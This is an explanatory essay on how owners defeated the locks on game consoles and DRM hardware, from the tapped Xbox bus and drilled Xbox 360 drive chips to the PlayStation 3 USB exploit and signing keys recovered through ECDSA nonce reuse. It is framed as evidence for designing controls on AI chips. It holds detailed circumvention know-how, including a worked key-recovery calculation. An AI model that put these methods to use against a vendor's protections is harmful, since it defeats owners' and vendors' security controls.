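# Game consoles and DRM hardware defeated by their owners, and what this implies for AI chip controls

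## How a device is locked against its own owner

Digital rights management (DRM) is technology that limits what the owner of a device or a copy can do with it. Game consoles, among the best-documented examples, are ordinary computers that run only software their maker has approved. Similar locks protect pay-television cards, the video signal between a disc player and a screen, and a line of graphics cards on which Nvidia limited cryptocurrency mining. In each case, the vendor needs to control hardware it has already sold to a stranger. Proposals for hardware-enabled mechanisms face the same problem. These are functions built into an AI chip to report, limit or verify how its holder uses it, and the chip may sit in a data center belonging to the state it is supposed to restrict. Consoles provide decades of evidence on how such locks hold up against owners with far fewer resources than a state.

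### Why vendors lock what they have sold

Console makers earn little or nothing on the machine itself. When Microsoft's games business announced a price rise in June 2026, it told customers that consoles typically sell for less than they cost to make (Xbox, 2026). Microsoft executive Lori Wright testified in the trial between Epic Games and Apple in May 2021 that the company never earns a profit on the sale of an Xbox and makes up the loss through games and subscriptions, according to GameSpot's *Epic V Apple Trial Wrap-Up*. Microsoft had reason to stress its losses on both occasions, but Notebookcheck also relayed an account of losses of "hundreds of dollars" on each current Xbox. An analyst cited by Notebookcheck estimated that Nintendo makes a gross margin of $23 on a Switch 2, but expected higher memory prices to turn that into a loss of $35 to $50 before the end of 2026.

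Console makers profit from software. Sony charges developers a commission of around 30% on sales in its PlayStation Store, as Fosse 107 reported, and it allows no other shop to sell digital games for the console. A consumer lawsuit in London claimed that this arrangement abused a dominant position, but the tribunal dismissed the claim in full in November 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Sony defeats $3.4b UK claim over PlayStation Store pricing* (2026). As a rough example, a vendor that loses $200 on a console and keeps 30% of each $60 game earns $18 a game, so it needs about eleven sales to recover the loss. Without the lock, owners could play copied games or use the subsidized machine only as a cheap computer, and the vendor would get none of those sales from them.

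Cheating also reduces revenue, because players who keep losing to cheats stop paying for online play. *SoK* (Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor, 2024), a review of attacks on circuit boards, therefore lists protecting fair competition alongside preventing piracy as a purpose of console security.

### The owner as attacker

Ordinary computer security protects a machine's owner from outsiders, but console security treats the owner as the adversary. Tony Chen, who began working on Xbox security in 2011 according to his Microsoft staff profile, *Tony Chen*, based the design of the Xbox One on this assumption. 3mdeb's *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019) summarizes a talk in which he explained it.

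An owner has advantages that a remote intruder lacks. The owner can work on the console for years, open the case, attach wires to any exposed connection and switch the machine on and off thousands of times. A ruined unit can be replaced for the price of another one. The 3mdeb summary mentions a group that bought several Xboxes and scraped a chip away layer by layer to learn where to drill. The owner also needs to find only one gap that the vendor failed to close before the product shipped. All units of a model share one design, so a method found on one console often works on all of them, which can mean tens of millions of machines. Security engineers call this a class break. *Console Hacking 2010* (bushing, marcan and sven, 2010) puts sales by the end of 2010 at over 70 million Nintendo Wiis, 40 million Xbox 360s and 35 million PlayStation 3s.

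Those three speakers were hobbyists who wanted to run their own code, including the Linux operating system, which Sony had once allowed on the PlayStation 3 and then removed. They did not present piracy as their goal. Software that owners write for a locked device without the vendor's permission is called homebrew. Homebrew developers and pirates want different things, but they need to get past many of the same barriers.

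No vendor expects to stop every attack at any price. According to 3mdeb, Microsoft aimed to make an attack on the Xbox One cost more than about ten games, or $600. That is a sensible ceiling for what an owner will spend on modifying one console. It is much less useful for estimating the cost of discovering the method, which one group can pay once, out of curiosity or for profit, before sharing the method with everyone else.

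### Hashes and signatures

To run approved software and refuse the rest, a device must be able to recognize approval. Two tools from cryptography make this possible.

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short number of fixed length. Changing a single character of the file gives a completely different number, and with a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file that produces the same number. A console could therefore store the hash of its approved operating system and check that the system it is about to load has the same hash. But if the stored hash were permanent, the vendor could never update the operating system.

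Public-key signatures remove that difficulty. The vendor creates two mathematically linked keys, keeps the private one at headquarters and puts the public one in every console. The private key makes signatures, and the public key can only check them. In RSA, a widely used scheme, the public key consists of a number *n*, which is the product of two secret primes, and an exponent *e*. The private key is another exponent, *d*. To sign a program with hash *h*, the vendor computes *s* = *h^d* mod *n*, the remainder after dividing *h^d* by *n*. The console computes *s^e* mod *n* and accepts the program if the result is *h*. With the toy values *n* = 33, *e* = 3 and *d* = 7, a hash of 2 gets the signature 29, since 2⁷ = 128 leaves a remainder of 29 when divided by 33. The console cubes 29, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 2, which matches the hash. Anyone can factor 33 into 3 and 11 and work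 out *d* from them, but no one has a practical way to do this when *n* has 600 digits.

Marking software in this way is called code signing, and unsigned code is software that the vendor has not approved. The method suits a device whose owner may attack it because nothing stored on the console, including the public key, can be used to forge a signature. The device only has to prevent anyone from replacing the key or skipping the check.

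### A secure start-up, step by step

A locked device applies such checks from the first instruction its processor executes until the game appears on the screen. The Xbox 360, released in 2005 and documented closely by Harrison and colleagues, runs them in the usual order.

When the power comes on, the processor first runs its boot ROM, which is code that cannot be changed after the chip is manufactured. In the Xbox 360, the boot ROM is a 32-kilobyte memory inside the processor. It fetches the next program, a loader, from a separate flash memory chip, decrypts it into a small working memory inside the processor, and checks Microsoft's RSA signature. If the signature is valid, the processor runs the copy it has just checked; otherwise, start-up stops. The loader is copied into the processor because an owner could replace a program left in flash after it was checked but before it ran.

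The loader then sets up main memory, turns on encryption for it and decrypts another loader, which verifies and decrypts the core of the system software and starts any updates to it. That software includes the hypervisor, a small program below the operating system that controls memory and which programs may run. The Xbox 360's hypervisor doesn't let any page of memory be both writable and executable, so an owner who gets data into memory cannot simply run it as a program. It also checks a program's signature before making the program's pages executable. Games load last and go through the same check.

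This sequence, in which each program checks the next before running it, is a chain of trust. Nothing checks the boot ROM. Together with the keys beside it, it usually forms the root of trust, the part of a system that all other security checks rely on. Thinkst's *Hacking the Xbox One*, an abstract of a talk on that console, calls the boot ROM the anchor of the entire chain. Because the boot ROM is permanent, an owner cannot rewrite it and the vendor cannot correct a mistake in it. A break earlier in the chain gives more control, because whoever takes over one program can alter everything that loads after it, while the programs before it remain intact.

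A signature check alone does not stop an owner from reinstalling an old version of the system with a flaw the vendor has since repaired, because that version's signature is still valid. The Xbox 360 counters this with fuses, which are one-time switches inside the chip. The loaders compare the fuses with version numbers in the software and refuse a version that is out of date. Other fuses in the same processor permanently disable its debugging functions and store a key unique to that console. An owner who extracts this key can rewrite the later start-up stages on that console only. A key shared by all consoles needs stricter protection. On the Xbox One, according to 3mdeb, only the boot ROM stage can access the global key.

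The other gap is main memory, which sits in separate chips. An owner could wait until every check has passed and then change the program in memory. The Xbox 360 therefore encrypts the hypervisor's memory and checks it for changes. It only encrypts other programs, because the processor has too little internal memory to hold hashes for all their pages. An owner who alters one of these pages cannot choose what it will decrypt to, but the console does not detect the change. Ordinary data, such as game textures, stays unencrypted so that the graphics chip can use it. The console uses new random values at every start, so an owner cannot record encrypted memory and play it back later.

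### The line between board and chip

All of these measures depend on some place the owner cannot reach, which in practice is the inside of a chip. Harrison and colleagues estimate that the features an attacker has to manipulate on a circuit board are a hundred to a million times larger than those on a chip. A soldering iron and a microscope are enough for much board-level work. To work inside a chip, an attacker needs microprobing stations or focused ion beams, and must find the few transistors that matter among perhaps more than a billion. In their account, good design forces an attacker to give up cheap attacks on the board for expensive ones on the chip.

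The Xbox One follows this rule strictly. Its designers trusted the 28-nanometer main chip and assumed that an owner controls everything outside it. *Guarding Against Physical Attacks* (Chen, 2019) lists flash storage, the hard drive and even main memory as sources whose data the console cannot trust. The designers of the original Xbox had less freedom to rely on the main chips for protection. According to Copetti's study of the Xbox 360's hardware, Intel and Nvidia would not share their chip designs for the original Xbox, so its protection ended up outside the two main chips, where owners could eavesdrop on it. For the Xbox 360, Microsoft insisted on a supplier that would share its designs, and IBM agreed.

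Attacking the chip itself is more expensive, but a determined specialist can do it. In February 2010 the engineer Christopher Tarnovsky told a conference in Washington that he had read almost all the code in a security chip made by Infineon, and had extracted data from licensing chips used in products such as the Xbox 360. "I can access all the keys and secrets on the chips," he said, according to Route Fifty's *Engineer shows how to crack a 'secure' TPM chip* (2010). Harrison and colleagues consider such attacks realistic for highly critical systems with states as adversaries.

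Some attacks reach the inside of a chip without opening it. In fault injection, or glitching, an owner briefly disturbs the power, clock or reset signal that the board supplies to the chip, so that the processor makes a useful error, such as skipping a comparison. The time a chip takes and the power it uses can also reveal what it is doing, and engineers call such unintended information a side channel. Harrison and colleagues class both as board-level attacks, since they exploit the behavior of an intact chip, and hold the designer responsible for defending against both. That seems right, and it means that moving secrets into the chip is not enough to protect them.

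### Four meanings of "hacked"

News reports use one word for four results, which differ in what the owner gains and in what the vendor can still do.

The mildest result of defeating a console's lock is that copied games run. Sony's first PlayStation (1994) looked for a signal in a wobble near the inner edge of the disc, which household CD writers could not reproduce. Prado's *Breaking the console* explains that owners soldered in a modchip, a small circuit that supplied the signal itself. The PlayStation did not check the code it ran, so getting past the drive's check let it run any program. The Xbox 360 also required code to be signed, so hacking its disc drive gave owners much less. They could play copied games, because an exact copy of a signed game keeps the valid signature and only the drive can judge whether the disc is genuine, but they could not start Linux, which had no signature.

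Unsigned code can also run while the start-up chain stays intact, because a signature shows who approved a program but does not guarantee that it is free of errors. On the Wii, owners loaded a saved game for *The Legend of Zelda: Twilight Princess* in which the hero's horse had an overlong name. The name overflowed the memory reserved for it, which caused the approved game to run code from the save file. Vendors can often fix such flaws with an update, as Sony did repeatedly on the PlayStation 4.

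Updates can't repair a broken root of trust. Hobbyists found an error in the boot ROM of the first Nintendo Switch that let them take control before any signature check, and Nintendo could fix it only in new hardware. Schneier (2026), in *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked*, relays a similar result for the original Xbox One, where two precisely timed voltage glitches give access to every level of the system, including the hypervisor. Neither break reveals the vendor's private signing key, because the key was never in the console.

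When that signing key becomes known, the console's checks still work as designed, but they approve whatever the key's new holders sign. This happened to the PlayStation 3 after Sony reused a number that must be new and secret for each signature. Prado notes that Sony could not easily withdraw the key because the console's root of trust depended on it.

Claims about a console's record can depend on which of the four the speaker means. Chen said in 2019 that every console before the Xbox One and PlayStation 4 had been modified for piracy, and that these two had gone nearly six years without a crack that enabled piracy or cheating. Prado lists several published attacks that run unsigned code on the PlayStation 4, but knows of no public break of its hardware root of trust.

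## Secrets exposed on the circuit board: the original Xbox and the Xbox 360 disc drive

The original Xbox went on sale in America on November 15, 2001, according to Copetti's *Xbox Architecture*. It was close to an ordinary PC, with an Intel processor and two Nvidia chips. One, the northbridge, drew the graphics and connected the processor to main memory. The other, the southbridge, handled the disc drive, the controllers and other peripherals. Microsoft hid the boot ROM in the southbridge, so at every start the processor had to fetch its first instructions and a secret key from there, unencrypted, across the circuit board. Andrew "bunnie" Huang, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), read both as they crossed the board.

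### A bus that seemed too fast to tap

The boot ROM protected a flash memory chip that any owner could unsolder and rewrite. The chip held a second loader and the operating system, both encrypted. The boot ROM decrypted the loader, checked it and started it. The loader then did the same for the operating system, which checked the signature on each game. The boot ROM used the RC4 cipher with a 128-bit key that was the same in every Xbox.

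Microsoft put the boot ROM in the Xbox's southbridge chip, although the processor would have been a safer place for it. Steil (2005), a member of the hobbyist Xbox Linux Project, which wanted to run Linux on the console, explains why in *17 Mistakes Microsoft Made in the Xbox Security System*. A custom processor would have cost much more than Intel's standard one, and Microsoft was already paying for a custom southbridge. The southbridge sent its data over HyperTransport, a very fast bus (a connection between chips), and a former Microsoft employee confirmed that the developers thought nobody could listen in on it.

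Microsoft had some reason to think that owners would not tap the Xbox's unencrypted HyperTransport bus. Commercial analyzers for HyperTransport cost more than $25,000, as Huang (2002) noted in *Keeping Secrets in Hardware*, and needed another expensive instrument to drive them. Encrypting the bus would, by Huang's estimate, have raised the power needed to drive it more than tenfold, because a well-encrypted bus is never idle. It also could have let a single wrong bit corrupt large blocks of data.

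Huang began with the flash chip. Its top 512 bytes, where an Intel processor fetches its first instruction, contained plausible start-up code with a decryption routine, but the routine turned the rest of the chip into noise. He then replaced those 512 bytes with instructions that do nothing, and the Xbox still started. In his log, *bunnie's adventures hacking the Xbox*, he concluded that the processor was getting its real instructions from the southbridge. Huang thought the code in flash was a deliberate decoy, but according to Steil it was an old version of the boot code that Microsoft's build tools had included by accident.

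Huang considered several ways to reach the hidden code. A specialist firm would have charged around $10,000 to read it from the southbridge under a microscope. Tapping main memory meant connecting to 128 data wires, and tapping the processor's own bus meant at least 64. HyperTransport had only ten distinct signals in the direction he needed, laid out in straight lines on the board, some with printed labels. Based on the advertised figures, he had feared a 400 MHz clock, but he measured 200 MHz.

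Huang designed a small circuit board with metal traces along one edge, spaced to match those of the bus. He shaped the edge with a belt sander, glued the board to the Xbox with epoxy and soldered its traces to those of the bus under a microscope. A converter chip passed the signals to an FPGA (a chip with user-configurable circuits), which recorded them. The recording contained data but no memory addresses, so Huang did not know which 16 bytes were the key. He tried each run of 16 consecutive bytes as a key until the decrypted output no longer looked random.

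Huang built the tap in late February 2002, a little over three months after the Xbox's launch. It took three weeks of his spare time, including five days of waiting for the board, and he put the cost at around $50 per board. That figure leaves out an FPGA board he had already built for other work and the use of a well-equipped MIT laboratory. In *Keeping Secrets In Hardware*, his slides for a conference that August, Huang (2002) estimated that a tap designed from scratch would cost $50 to $100 to make.

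Some of the methods Huang rejected later became cheap as well. Microsoft had disabled the processor's debug port by grounding a pin underneath the chip, and Huang judged that bypassing this would be too expensive. When the security firm RET2 (2023) returned to the idea two decades later, debuggers that had sold for between $9,000 and more than $40,000 were selling for $25 to $75, and five custom adapter boards cost $40 with shipping. A researcher soldered one of the boards between the processor and the motherboard and read out the whole boot ROM. A vendor that hides a secret in hardware therefore has to consider what the tools for reading it will cost years after the sale.

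### A check that no longer checked

Learning the key would have helped owners much less if the boot ROM had verified the loader properly. The ROM had just 512 bytes for all its code, so Microsoft left out a separate hash function. The ROM only compared the last 32 bits of the decrypted loader with a fixed number.

That check could have caught tampering under the cipher Microsoft first planned to use. In that cipher, each piece of data affected the decryption of everything after it, so changing one byte would have garbled the rest of the loader, including the last 32 bits. But Harrison and colleagues recount that Microsoft changed the cipher late in the design, and that its engineers did not realize the new one lacked this property.

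RC4 uses its key to generate a long stream of bytes that look random. It combines each of them with one byte of the encrypted file:

*p* = *c* ⊕ *k*

Here *c* is the encrypted byte, *k* the byte from the stream and *p* the decrypted byte. The operation ⊕ compares two bytes bit by bit and gives 1 where the bits differ and 0 where they match. If four encrypted bits are 1010 and the stream supplies 0110, the result is 1100. Changing the last encrypted bit makes the result 1101 and changes nothing else in the file. An owner could therefore alter any part of the loader except its last four bytes, and the check would still succeed.

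The mistake was easy to overlook. In his August 2002 slides, Huang still wrote that changing the encrypted data would corrupt everything after it. Steil identifies the abandoned cipher as RC5, but Huang describes it in his log as a modified RC4.

Keeping the first cipher would not have protected the Xbox once the key was public. Both ciphers use the same key to encrypt and decrypt, so anyone who knew the key and the fixed number could encrypt their own loader. Huang recommended public-key signatures instead, but doubted that the code for them would fit into 512 bytes, and Steil believes it cannot fit.

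In an expensive response, Microsoft scrapped thousands of finished southbridges and had new ones made with a new key and an additional hash. Few bytes remained for the hash, so the engineers based it on the Tiny Encryption Algorithm (TEA), a cipher with very short code.

TEA makes a poor hash function. According to Steil, if an attacker flips both bit 16 and bit 31 of a 32-bit word, the hash stays the same. His group learned of the weakness from Bruce Schneier's textbook on cryptography. They flipped such a pair of bits to change the destination of a jump instruction in the loader. The hash still matched, so the boot ROM accepted the loader, which then jumped to code that the hobbyists had placed in flash memory.

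### Routes around the check

Some hobbyists looked for a way into the Xbox that did not use Microsoft's key. They were writing free replacement software for the console and did not want to include the key in it, partly because they feared American copyright law.

Hackers found a weakness in the way the original Xbox prepared its memory. To save money, Microsoft had bought all the memory chips Samsung could supply, including some unstable at their rated speed. Each Xbox therefore had to test its memory at start-up and find a speed that worked. The code for this, together with decryption and hashing, would have needed at least 2 kilobytes, so Microsoft put a small interpreter in the boot ROM and stored its commands in flash memory, where they were neither encrypted nor checked.

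A hobbyist known as visor combined these start-up commands with a mistaken assumption Microsoft had made about the processor. If the loader failed its check, the boot ROM had to switch itself off, so that nobody could read it, and then stop the processor. Microsoft placed the instruction that switched it off at the end of the address space, expecting the processor to halt with an error when it tried to go past the last address. AMD's processors do this, but Intel's continue at address zero, and Microsoft had changed from AMD to Intel during development. Visor used the start-up commands to write a jump at address zero that led into flash memory, then made the check fail on purpose so that the processor would reach the jump and follow it.

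The interpreter blocked the command to switch off the boot ROM early, but it checked for only one exact address. The hardware ignored seven bits of that address, so 127 other addresses had the same effect. When one of them was used to switch off the boot ROM, the processor went on to run whatever the flash chip held at the same place. Steil says the incomplete check gave his group the idea of where to attack.

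The simplest way to read the boot ROM was to connect a single processor pin, A20, to ground, which forces one bit of every memory address to zero. Intel had kept this feature, called the A20 gate, for programs written for the earliest PCs. On the Xbox, grounding the pin moved the processor's starting point down by one megabyte, out of the boot ROM and into flash memory. The boot ROM stayed switched on, so a small program in flash could copy it out over a slow bus. Steil's group used this method to read the repaired boot ROM two weeks after the new consoles first appeared, without having to tap HyperTransport.

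### What the savings cost

Another cost-saving measure made modchips easy to install. Buying blank flash chips and programming them on the finished board was cheaper than buying them already programmed. To allow this, the Xbox started from an external memory if its flash chip was empty, and Microsoft left the feature active in the consoles it sold. The first modchips connected to the flash chip with 31 wires. Later ones needed nine, because grounding one data line made the flash chip look empty, so the console started from the modchip instead. Some had spring-loaded pins and needed no soldering.

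Factory testing created a similar opening. Huang pointed out that the back of the motherboard had test points for every pin of the flash chip, so someone could build a jig to reprogram many consoles without soldering.

The first repair had added the weak TEA hash and left the wrap-around error in place, but Microsoft chose not to pay to replace the southbridge again. Steil believes a second replacement would have made modchips almost impossible. That seems too optimistic, because the A20 pin let owners bypass the southbridge's code entirely, and a new chip would have had to block that method too. Microsoft replaced the rewritable flash with permanently programmed memory in the last version of the console, but modchips still worked because the old southbridge still accepted an external memory.

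Money does not explain every flaw, since Microsoft could have learned about the A20 pin and the wrap-around behavior from Intel's manuals, and about TEA from a standard textbook. But the small boot ROM made such errors more likely and harder to correct. Its small size meant the engineers had to improvise where they would otherwise have used well-tested methods.

Even a signature check in the southbridge would not have been enough. According to Huang's slides, precisely timed pulses on the bus could replace the processor's first instruction, and moving the boot ROM into the processor would make this extremely difficult. Microsoft made this change in the Xbox 360.

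### The disc drive as a witness

Shortly before the Xbox 360 went on sale, the programmer Jeff Atwood wrote in Coding Horror's *How to fit three bugs in 512 bytes of security code* that he expected Microsoft not to repeat such beginners' mistakes. He was largely right about the new boot ROM, but the disc drive had many of the old faults.

According to 3mdeb, an owner who wants to play a copied game can either make a perfect copy of the disc or make the console accept an imperfect one. Xbox 360 discs carried extra security data on inner rings that standard drives could not reach. Since only the drive could examine the disc, the console's processor had to rely on the drive's report. Each console shared a secret key with its own drive and used it to encrypt this exchange. The console could use the key to identify the drive, but not to check the drive's software, or firmware. An owner who knew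 the key could install firmware that reported a copy as genuine.

Free60's *DVD Drive* lists Xbox 360 drives from Hitachi-LG, Toshiba-Samsung, BenQ and Lite-On, and notes that modified firmware existed for every model. Harrison and colleagues trace the contest over modified firmware from one revision to the next.

One early drive model stored its key unencrypted in a separate flash chip and did not verify its firmware. Owners copied the key into modified firmware and wrote that to the drive. Another early model encrypted and checked its firmware but had a factory mode for installing new versions, which owners entered with a special disc or by connecting a few pins. *Flashing iXtreme LT*, a hobbyist's account, describes the Samsung, Hitachi and BenQ drives as easy to modify from a PC, while most versions of a later Lite-On drive required hardware changes. For one of these versions, the hobbyist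 cut traces on the drive's circuit board and repaired them afterwards.

Microsoft next shipped a drive with its flash memory in the same package as the controller chip, so owners could no longer read it directly. But they soon found that the drive sent its key over a serial line if they opened it halfway with the power disconnected and then reconnected the power. At first they bought older drives and programmed them with the new drive's key and model name. Later they discovered commands that made the new drive erase its firmware, after which it entered maintenance mode and accepted a modified version. The next revision sent the key over the ordinary data cable instead of the serial line.

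When Microsoft finally removed this function, hobbyists guessed that a drive without firmware would still enter maintenance mode. They connected the drive's power supply to ground through a resistor, which lowered the voltage until the controller could not read its memory properly. Every byte came back as the value found in blank memory, so the controller entered maintenance mode and the hobbyists copied out the contents. The next revision had no protection, and they broke it immediately.

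### The drilled chip

In the slimmer Xbox 360, Microsoft physically blocked changes to the disc drive's firmware. A tiny wire inside the controller's package connected the flash memory's write-protect pin to ground. The drive still did not verify a signature on its firmware, so cutting the wire defeated the protection. Hobbyists opened a package, located the wire and worked out where to drill from the outside to cut it.

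They called this the Kamikaze attack. According to Kotaku Australia, a misplaced hole or an oversized drill bit could permanently ruin the drive. The first people to try it marked the spot with a ruler and pencil. Sellers later offered kits that helped position the hole and warned of drilling too deep. Working inside a chip usually requires expensive equipment, but this wire ran through the package around the silicon, where a hand drill could reach it.

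In 2005 Chris Satchell, who worked on Xbox technology at Microsoft, told the BBC that someone would eventually get around the console's security, but that the method would not necessarily work on another person's machine. He was right about the keys, because a key taken from one console did not work on another, so each owner had to modify a drive or pay someone to do it. But the technique worked on every drive of the same revision, and anyone who bought a kit could use it without repeating the original research.

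Microsoft also tried to use the console to detect modified drive firmware. According to release notes for the first modified slim-drive firmware, published by 360-HQ, the console could query any part of the drive's firmware and working memory while the drive was running. The queries varied so that owners could not use recorded answers. The modified firmware hid its changes and gave the replies the original would have given.

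### The final pairing

A later drive resisted all these methods, but the console's processor held a copy of the drive's key. Owners who had taken over the processor with a glitching attack could read the key there and then fit a replacement controller that accepted any firmware. 360-HQ reported on a replacement circuit board for all slim drives, with firmware that needed only the key from the original. These attacks stopped working when Microsoft combined a drive that did not release its key with a processor that resisted glitching.

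Harrison and colleagues attribute most of the earlier breaks to a failure to verify the drive's firmware cryptographically. Microsoft closed one way into maintenance mode after another, but the drive still ran whatever its memory contained. Checks from the console could not make up for this, because the modified firmware supplied the answers. If a system has to trust a peripheral's report, the peripheral needs its own secure start-up, and any key they share needs equal protection at both ends.

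The Xbox One's drive has this kind of start-up. The console treats data from the drive as untrusted, according to 3mdeb. But it still depends on the drive to recognize a genuine disc, so Harrison and colleagues count the drive as the only security-critical chip outside the main one.

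## Master keys recovered by algebra or leaked: PlayStation 3, HDCP and PlayStation 5

Huang had recommended public-key signatures as a fix for the Xbox, because the key that makes a signature never has to leave the vendor. Sony used them throughout the PlayStation 3, released in November 2006. Four years later, a group of hobbyists calculated several of Sony's private signing keys from signatures that Sony had distributed.

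### The layers of the PlayStation 3

The console's main chip, the Cell, had one general-purpose core and several smaller ones called SPUs. Software on the general-purpose core ran at three levels, with games at the top, an operating system called GameOS (level 2, or lv2) below them, and a hypervisor (level 1, or lv1) at the bottom.

Sony kept its keys away from all three levels. One SPU could run in isolation, which closed most of its memory to the rest of the chip, including the hypervisor. Small programs called loaders ran on this isolated SPU, where they decrypted each piece of software and checked its signature before the general-purpose core could run it. Someone who took over the general-purpose core still could not read the keys.

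In their December 2010 talk, bushing and colleagues, who called their group fail0verflow, listed the programs in this chain and what Sony could do about each one if it failed. Revoking a program means blacklisting it, so that consoles refuse it even though its signature is valid.

| Program | Job | Can Sony update it? | Can Sony revoke old versions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| bootldr | starts lv0 | no | no |
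| lv0 | starts the hypervisor | yes | no |
| metldr | starts the other loaders | no | no |
| lv1ldr | decrypts the hypervisor | yes | no |
| lv1 | hypervisor | yes | no |
| lv2ldr | decrypts GameOS | yes | no |
| lv2 | GameOS | yes | yes |
| appldr | decrypts games | yes | yes |

The design left GameOS, the operating system running above the hypervisor, poorly protected. Unlike the Xbox 360's hypervisor, Sony's made memory pages executable whenever GameOS requested it, without checking that the code was genuine. GameOS also allowed the same memory to be both writable and executable. Almost any memory error in GameOS would therefore let an attacker run code, and an attacker who altered GameOS could disable its checks on games.

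### Two attacks that did not reach the keys

In January 2010 George Hotz, an American hacker already known for unlocking the iPhone, announced he had broken into the hypervisor. He started from Linux, which Sony still allowed on the older model. Linux ran above the hypervisor and could reach only the memory the hypervisor assigned to it in a page table, a list that maps the addresses a program uses to physical locations in memory.

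Hotz's program had the hypervisor enter one block of memory in the page table many times, then requested that the block be freed, which required the hypervisor to delete every entry. During the deletions, Hotz sent a pulse of about 40 nanoseconds into the connection to main memory, and occasionally one deletion failed to register. The hypervisor's records then showed the block as free, but Linux could still write to it. The program requested new page tables until the hypervisor happened to put one in that block. Linux could then edit its own page table to gain access to all of memory, including the hypervisor.

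This let Hotz copy and study the hypervisor, but the keys stayed in the isolated SPU. The attack also required soldering and depended on Linux, which Sony removed from the older consoles that spring.

The next attack, PSJailbreak, needed no soldering. It was a USB stick that took over GameOS while the console was starting. Sellers began offering it in August 2010, and clones soon followed. The stick imitated a USB hub with a series of devices being plugged in and unplugged. Every USB device sends its host a description of itself, which includes the description's length. According to bushing and colleagues, one of the fake devices delivered the attacker's code inside an oversized description. Others gave inconsistent lengths for their descriptions, so GameOS read bytes left over from one device as the length of another's description and got 12,212 bytes. GameOS then overwrote part of its own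 records, replacing a pointer to its functions for handling a device with a pointer to the attacker's code.

PSJailbreak changed GameOS without affecting the hypervisor or the isolated SPU. This was enough to let pirates run copied games from the hard drive.

Sony fixed the USB error in an update, but owners found a way to go back to the earlier version. Sony's repair centers put consoles into service mode with a USB device called a jig. The console verified the jig using an HMAC, a code computed from a message and a secret key. Checking an HMAC requires the same key as making one, so every console had to contain the key. Once hobbyists had extracted it, they could build their own jigs and use a leaked Sony service program to install the earlier version. A signature would have been safer, because the console would have held only a public key.

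### Getting the loaders to give up their keys

Fail0verflow used the USB attack to put Linux back on the console, including the slim model, which Sony had never allowed to run it. Their program replaced GameOS in memory and let them operate the machine from another computer. They could then send any of Sony's encrypted programs to the isolated SPU and get it back decrypted. This let them read all the code Sony had relied on keeping secret, without knowing any of the keys.

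They read the loaders' code and found an error in how it handled the revocation list, which was meant to let Sony block compromised software. When lv2ldr started, it copied the list from shared memory into its isolated memory. It took the list's length from a field in the list itself and did not check whether that much data would fit. An attacker could therefore supply a list with an excessive length, which ran past the end of its buffer and overwrote the loader's own code. The isolated SPU, the most protected part of the console, then ran the attacker's code, and the attacker could copy out the loader's keys.

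These were keys for the AES cipher, which uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt. Sony encrypted its program files in layers. The loader's AES key decrypted a second key, which decrypted a block of information about the file, including its signature. With the AES keys, fail0verflow could decrypt Sony's programs on an ordinary computer and read the signatures. They still could not produce a new signature, which required a private key that Sony had never put in any console.

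### One nonce for every signature

Sony signed its programs with the elliptic curve digital signature algorithm (ECDSA). An elliptic curve, for this purpose, is a set of points that can be added together. The starting point, *G*, is public. Computing *dG*, which is *G* added to itself *d* times, is quick even for enormous *d*, but nobody knows a practical way to recover *d* from the result. The private key is the number *d*, and the public key is the point *dG*. All other calculations use remainders after division by *n*, the number of different points that *G* generates.

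To sign a program with hash *z*, the vendor chooses a nonce *k*, a number that must be fresh and secret for each signature. The vendor computes the point *kG*, and its horizontal coordinate, reduced mod *n*, becomes *r*. The vendor then computes

*s* = *k*⁻¹(*z* + *rd*) mod *n*

where *k*⁻¹ is the number that leaves a remainder of 1 when multiplied by *k* and divided by *n*. The signature is the pair (*r*, *s*).

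An attacker who has one signature knows *r*, *s*, *z* and *n* but neither *k* nor *d*. One equation with two unknowns does not determine either of them. A second signature normally brings a new nonce with it, so there are two equations and three unknowns, and collecting more does not help. But if the vendor uses the same nonce twice, both signatures have the same *r*, and the equations become

*s*₁*k* = *z*₁ + *rd* and *s*₂*k* = *z*₂ + *rd* (mod *n*).

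Subtracting one from the other removes the private key:

*k* = (*z*₁ − *z*₂)(*s*₁ − *s*₂)⁻¹ mod *n*

Putting *k* back into the first equation gives

*d* = (*s*₁*k* − *z*₁)*r*⁻¹ mod *n*.

For example, suppose that *n* = 101 and that two signatures share *r* = 20. One has *z*₁ = 8 and *s*₁ = 97, and the other has *z*₂ = 50 and *s*₂ = 19. The difference between the hashes is −42, which is 59 mod 101, and the difference between the *s* values is 78. The inverse of 78 is 79, because 78 × 79 = 6,162, which is one more than 61 × 101. So *k* is the remainder when 59 × 79 = 4,661 is divided by 101, which is 15.

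The private key *d* comes from *s*₁*k* − *z*₁ = 97 × 15 − 8 = 1,447, which leaves a remainder of 33 when divided by 101. Multiplying 33 by 96, the inverse of 20 modulo 101, gives 3,168, which leaves a remainder of 37, so *d* = 37. The second signature confirms this, because 50 + 20 × 37 = 790 and 19 × 15 = 285 both leave a remainder of 83.

An attacker can now sign anything. For a program with hash 60, reusing *k* = 15 and *r* = 20 gives *s* = 87, and a console would accept the resulting signature as Sony's own. The actual numbers have dozens of digits, but a computer does the same calculation almost instantly.

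The mistake is also easy to notice because, as Trail of Bits' *ECDSA* explains, two signatures made with the same nonce have the same *r*. Sony could have found it by signing two files and comparing the signatures.

It is less clear why Sony's nonce repeated. In the newsgroup thread *Alleged recovery of PS3 ECDSA private key from signatures* (Grieu, 2010), one participant quoted an observation from another site that each loader key had its own nonce, which stayed the same across versions of that loader, almost as if Sony had treated it as part of the key. Another participant suspected that Sony had failed to start its random number generator properly. The first explanation fits the pattern better, though a badly started generator might also have produced it if Sony signed each loader in the same fixed routine.

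An attacker can recover an ECDSA private key even if only part of each nonce is predictable. Trail of Bits describe an error in YubiKeys, small devices for secure login, that fixed as many as 80 bits of the nonce. Five signatures are enough to recover such a key. With a 256-bit curve, four predictable bits can suffice if the attacker collects enough signatures. Trail of Bits recommend EdDSA, a related method that derives the nonce without a random number generator. Some participants in the newsgroup thought RSA would have been safer, but Grieu pointed out that a single calculation error while making an RSA signature by a common shortcut can also reveal the private key.

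### What Sony could and could not repair

Engadget's *Hackers obtain PS3 private cryptography key due to epic programming fail?* covered fail0verflow's December 29, 2010 talk the same day and noted that the group had not yet shown any proof. A demonstration video followed, and the group promised to release tools within a month that would eventually put Linux on every PlayStation 3 sold.

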